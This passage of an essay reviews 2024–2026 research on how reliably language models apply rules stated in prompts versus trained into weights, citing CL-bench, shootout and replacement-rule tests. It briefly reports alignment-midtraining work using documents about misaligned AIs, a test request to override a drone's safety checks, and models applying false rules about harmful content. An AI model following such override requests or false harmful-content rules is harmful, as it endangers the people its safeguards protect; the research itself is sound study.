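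OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with documents. Training on text about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the text, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. It also did not carry over to more realistic chats and tasks, where documents about well-behaved and misaligned AIs led to similar scores. The two companies used different models and documents, so both results could be right. But Lindsey (2026), writing at Anthropic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The good results from advice and reasons therefore seem to be the exception.

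### Persistence, revisability, legibility and reach

The most obvious difference is that a prompted rule lasts only as long as it is in the text, while a trained rule is present in every conversation. This persistence matters a great deal to a company, but only someone who accepts Nava's definition of using a rule must treat it as the test of whether a rule is operative. Trained rules can also fade, as OpenAI found when it trained its model further.

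A rule is easier to revise in a prompt than in the weights, and this affects how well we can test whether the rule guides the model. Anyone can change "thirty days" to "sixty days" in a prompt and see at once whether the refunds change. After distillation there is no sentence to edit, so a developer has to train the model again and then check what else changed. It is therefore easier to find evidence that a rule in a prompt guides the model, whereas for a rule in the weights one can usually show only that the model conforms to it.

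Anyone can read a prompt, but finding out what a model learned in training takes an investigation. Lindsey describes such investigations at Anthropic, which often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, and adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Whether a rule is easy to read has no effect on whether the model follows it. A clear system prompt is useful because a company can see what it asked for, but it doesn't show what the model is doing.

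The difference that matters for the philosophical question is how widely a rule applies. Training applies a rule across more conversations, but a rule should also cover every case that falls under it, however the case is phrased, and rules in a prompt often do this better. The rule about "Charlotte's Web" failed in the weights because of its word order. If covering its cases is part of what makes a rule operative, a stated rule can be more operative in a prompt than in the weights.

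Training can also produce rules that generalize very well, as it did with the animals and cities, where the network learned from cases that required the step rather than from a statement of the rule. View one is therefore right that operative rules can be stored in the weights, but storing a sentence there does not make the model follow it. The prompt seems to be the better place for a rule that the model has only read.

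## How reliably models apply the rules they are given

A model can be given a rule in plain words and still fail to apply it. For example, a model might repeat a company's thirty-day refund rule when asked and still refund a sixty-day-old order. Results published in 2026 range from perfect scores on the rules of a short game to failure on nearly three-quarters of the tasks in a test built on long documents.

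### Tasks that depend on unfamiliar rules

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published in February, tests whether a model can use knowledge found only in its prompt. Experts wrote 500 long texts, such as the legal code of an invented country and the manual for a fictional drone service. They made up some of the material, altered real material, or drew on sources too obscure or recent for models to have learned much from them. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so memory is almost no help.

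The texts come with 1,899 tasks, of which 566 concern rule systems: new games, mathematical formalisms, programming languages, regulations and technical standards. These resemble the question about Tam, but their prompts average about 12,000 tokens. Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

The newest scores come from *Learning to Learn from Context* (27 September 2026), in which the AllSpark Team ran several newer models on the same tasks.

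| Model | Date of result | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten frontier models | February 2026 | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | 23.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | September 2026 | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | September 2026 | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 27.0% |
| Hy4-preview | September 2026 | 27.6% |

The September comparison includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably understates what the strongest models can do. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion test that replaces the reference documents with everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records. Scores on that test are lower, and Hy4-preview solved 21.5% of its tasks.

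In February the models did about as well on rule systems as on the whole test, but their scores varied greatly with the kind of rule. All ten solved more than 29% of the tasks about regulations, while most solved fewer than 15% of those about mathematical formalisms.

### One missed requirement

A model that scores 17% on CL-bench may still apply most rules correctly, because it must meet every criterion to solve a task. Suppose every task had 17 criteria and a model met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve about 17% of tasks (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). At 95% per criterion, it would solve about 42%. Real failures are not independent, since a model that misreads a document probably misses several criteria at once, so this calculation can't recover the true rate per criterion. *ContextGuard* (2026) similarly notes that a model may follow the main line of reasoning and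 still fail on a few scattered requirements.

Dou's group also sorted the failures by type. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored something in the text, 61.5% misused something and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction, and many failed in more than one way. Models with higher scores tended to ignore the text less often, but for all ten models, 60% to 66% of failures involved misusing it. The better models therefore seem to have improved more at finding what matters in a text than at applying it.

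Many of the requirements are easy to overlook. In July 2026, researchers classified 31,592 of the criteria and judged that 55.4% clearly test whether an answer meets a local specification, such as an unusual format or a rule about what a complete answer must contain, while 22.6% clearly test whether the model picked up the text's content. The user's question left out 76.7% of the specifications, but the researchers could trace 95.5% of them to the text. Twelve methods that had models look things up, or reflect on or check their answers, helped only a little. Having GPT-5.1 list the specifications first, then check its answer against the list and repair it, raised its score by 5.6 points to 28.14%.

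*Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) tests a similar method. The system turns each text into a structured checklist, writes small programs that check some of the rules, and sends the model a list of violations to fix. For one task with 14 criteria, it extracted 50 rules, the programs found four violations in the first draft, and the corrected answer met every criterion. Kimi K2.5 solved 21.4% of all tasks with the system and 15.4% without it.

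Both methods repeat rules in the prompt, as Achilles did in his notebook. Repeating them did not persuade the Tortoise, but it helped these models, presumably because they could already apply many of the rules once something drew attention to them. Qi and colleagues believe that a model can usually meet any single requirement. The results for the smallest of their four models fit this explanation less well, since its overall score rose by only half a point and its score on rule systems fell from 11.0% to 9.7%.

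### Slips and missing rules

A child who never learned to carry will work out 27 × 3 as 61, and will make the same mistake in every multiplication that needs a carry and in no others. An adult who can carry may occasionally write 61 too, when tired or in a hurry. Telling the two apart requires seeing a series of their answers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference allows for the adult's mistake, since interference can keep a built-in rule from showing in behaviour. But interference could be used to explain away almost any failure, so it helps to decide beforehand what failures caused by interference should look like. They should become more common as a text gets longer or has more rules. They should nearly disappear when there is one short rule and little else to do, whereas a system without the rule would fail even then.

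Slips should also depend little on the rule's subject. If a model does well when a rule agrees with its training and badly when the two conflict, its answers probably came from its training in both cases. Rewording the rule should not matter much either, if the model understands the new wording. Ignoring a rule tends to produce one particular wrong answer, the one that would be right without the rule, while slips can produce many different ones.

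A third possibility is that a model can apply a rule but a habit from training outweighs it, as may have happened with the redefined logical operators. On a single test this looks the same as a missing rule, but a model that can apply the rule should do so when nothing in its training conflicts with it.

### Rules that contradict what a model learned

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir et al., May 2026) tested models on a penalty shootout in which each team takes five shots. It changed the rules in simple ways. For example, a team might score by missing the net, or the team with the lowest score might win. In one version, the players shoot a net into a ball. Each prompt stated the rules and described the ten shots, and the model had to name the winner, which requires only counting.

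The models that Albright and colleagues class as non-reasoning scored around 90%. They were sensitive to changes in the rules and made more mistakes when the researchers also swapped the ball and the net. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 100%.

A model that ignored the rule about missing and counted hits as usual would name the wrong winner in every game except a tie. Each shot was equally likely to hit or miss, so five shots each produce a tie in 252 of 1,024 cases, and such a model would score about 25%. The models averaged near 90%, so most of them were applying the changed rule most of the time, although a few could have ignored it without lowering the average much. Giving the models three solved games under the same rule lowered their scores, which is odd if they were relying on resemblance to examples.

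The shootout prompt contains everything the model needs. A harder task is to accept one strange premise while still relying on everything else learned in training. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* with yes-or-no questions about causes. In one, they told a model that excessive rain makes deserts expand and asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. To answer "yes", the model has to combine this premise with the fact, learned in training, that cacti grow in deserts.

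GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with what they had learned, and 60% to 75% when it added something new, such as that rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the premise contradicted what they had learned, their scores fell to around 50%, the same as guessing. Their answers switched between the stored fact and the one in the prompt.

This looks like the pattern of a missing rule, because one added sentence is a small load. But a reader told that rain makes deserts expand might well take it for a mistake. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training models to be factually accurate pushes them towards their stored knowledge, which would then outweigh the premise. Misunderstanding the question can't be the only cause. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations, its score rose to about 90% on new information but improved only slightly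 on contradictions.

An older result shows how much the outcome can depend on the subject. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Instruction Following*, gave models general rules, such as one for working out who is whose uncle, and then replaced the conclusion of each rule with a random wrong one. The right answer was now whatever followed from the altered rule. With only the relevant rule in the prompt, two OpenAI models scored as follows:

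| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo, true rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo, false rule | GPT-4o, true rule | GPT-4o, false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | 99% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Common sense | 97% | 82% | 89% | 87% |
| Family relations | 95% | 99% | 81% | 38% |
| Harmful content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |

A model's score on true rules is weak evidence that it used them, because it may already have known the answers. When the AllSpark Team checked one model for memorisation, the model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document, but scored almost zero after the team changed the names and numbers in it.

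The scores with false rules are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo applied the false rules about harmful content every time, and the more capable GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-4o was generally able to use a stated rule, since the rules were equally simple for both models and it applied false rules about legal judgments without trouble. The scores alone do not show why it usually did not apply the rules about harmful content. Perhaps its training on harmful content outweighed them, or it treated them as errors, as Claude may have done with the redefined NAND gate.

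These conflicts are the best evidence for view four in this area. But the reasoning models' perfect scores on the shootout show that familiar patterns do not always override the stated rules, and GPT-4o may have been following a different rule, one against accepting falsehoods.

### Many rules at once

In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (November 2026), Kutomanov gave models a list of replacement rules and a text of random words, which removes the influence of stored knowledge. A rule might, for example, replace "lamp" with "river". The model had to copy the text and make every replacement, and a program compared each word of the result with the correct version.

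Kutomanov distinguishes between a model losing its place in the text, keeping its place but making the wrong replacement, and changing a word that no rule covers, which he calls a misfire. He estimated that seven mostly small models could each handle between 10 and 36 rules before the share of correct replacements fell to half. Every model's odds of losing its place were at least 100 times higher when it had to replace every eligible word than when replacements were rarest.

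Two of these errors look like slips. A model could not have learned from its training data that "river" replaces "lamp", so a correct replacement has to come from the rule. The errors increase with the number of rules, and thirty-six is not many for a long document, since Qi and colleagues extracted 50 from a single text.

Misfires are harder to explain as slips. Dipankar Sarkar reanalysed GPT-4o mini's answers to an earlier version of the test and found that 95% of the wrongly changed words had become the replacement word from one of the rules. Even when the prompt contained a single rule, misfires outnumbered failed replacements by more than 20 to one, though that may be partly because most words in such a text need no replacement. The model was producing the rule's result where its condition was not met, like calling Lom dax because the word "dax" appears in the zorp rule. View four would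 predict this, because reading a word makes a model more likely to produce it. Sarkar could use only the 38% of answers that had kept their line structure, so the figures may not hold for the rest.

Stronger models also do worse as inputs get longer. On CL-bench, all the models that Dou and colleagues plotted solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest texts and the longest. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did quite well on texts of at least 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed when the researchers made the tasks harder.

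GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the CL-bench tasks at high reasoning effort and 21.2% at low. More time to reason should prevent many of these failures if they are slips like those people make. The gain was small, so either the extra reasoning did not go into checking, or the model could not catch many of the errors unaided. The lists of violations that Qi and colleagues supplied helped more.

Kutomanov also describes other researchers' tests that suggest the failures are slips. In one, models wrote code for short animations that had to meet 7 to 14 requirements, and the researchers collected 32 attempts at each request. Of the failed animations, 31.6% missed exactly one requirement. For 8.3% of the requests, each requirement was met in at least one of the 32 attempts, but no attempt met them all. This suggests that the models could meet each requirement individually, though they may have met a few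 by luck.

Load affects some rules more than others. In another test that Kutomanov reports, Mistral Large 3 acted as an agent with a list of required actions and a list of prohibited ones. Its obedience to the prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of the conversation to 33% at the sixteenth, while it carried out the required actions every time. A general decline in obedience would have affected both kinds of rule. Perhaps each required action leaves an example in the conversation for the model to repeat, while obeying a prohibition leaves no example. If so, the model's perfect obedience to the requirements came partly from copying earlier turns rather than from following the rule.

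### The same rule in other words

Sun and colleagues also wrote their rules in two forms, as English sentences and as formulas in first-order logic. In the test on family relations, GPT-4o had to find the one relevant rule among 31. It answered 59% of the questions correctly with the English rules and 43% with the formulas. Accuracy was higher with English in most of their comparisons, but about the same for both forms on questions about mathematical theorems.

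These models learned mainly from ordinary language, so formulas may be harder for them to read. Someone who applies a tax rule correctly in English might fail to apply it in logical notation and still understand it. The researchers produced some of the formulas by prompting ChatGPT, which may also have introduced mistakes. The gap that tuned models showed between letters and numbers as answer labels is harder to explain in these ways.

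The 2024 tests showed that finding the relevant rule and applying it are separate difficulties. Sun and colleagues distinguish triggering errors, in which a model fails to pick out the relevant rule, from execution errors, in which it picks the right rule but misapplies it. On family relations, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 95% with one rule in the prompt to around 60% with three and 42% with 31. The relevant rule was just as easy to apply each time, so most of the drop probably came from triggering errors.

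### Stating a rule and applying it

Of the failures in these results, one by Gemini 3 Pro on CL-bench comes closest to the Tortoise's. The model was given the documentation for a drone delivery service, including a safety function that every flight has to call to obtain legal clearance. The user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to use a function that would override the safety checks. The documentation contains no such function, and the system prompt required the model to refuse unsafe requests and offer an alternative that followed the rules.

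Gemini met two of the four criteria. It correctly refused, but the alternative procedure it then wrote left out the call for clearance, the drone's number and the destination. Its explanation mentioned the error code ERR-1002, which belongs to the part of the documentation about clearance. The model had therefore evidently processed something about the clearance rule, but it did not apply the rule when writing the procedure.

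Albright and colleagues cite earlier research in which models, much like Ryle's pupil, state rules correctly and then violate them. Such a failure need not mean that the rule is absent. A model can state a rule mostly by copying a sentence from the prompt, but to apply the rule it must recognise when it matters, and it could fail at this even if it states the rule reliably. People also do this, for example when they recite a packing list and then forget their passport.

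These results don't show how often models are in the Tortoise's position of understanding a rule without acting on it. CL-bench does not test whether models can repeat the rules they break, so a failure could mean that the model overlooked the rule, misunderstood it, or understood it and did not act on it. A more direct test would be to have the model state the rule and apply it in separate runs with the same prompt, then count the cases where it states the rule correctly but fails to apply it. Running each question several times would also help distinguish occasional slips from missing rules, since a model that lacks the rule should fail nearly every time.

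Training can reduce the failures, whatever their cause. The AllSpark Team changed the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents so that a model could not answer questions about them from memory. They generated questions and kept those that a larger model could answer only with the document. Training a 35-billion-weight Qwen model on about 10,000 of the answers raised its score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 24.6%. Its scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed.

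That training did not include the new documents in CL-bench, so the model improved by getting better at using whatever rules a text contains.
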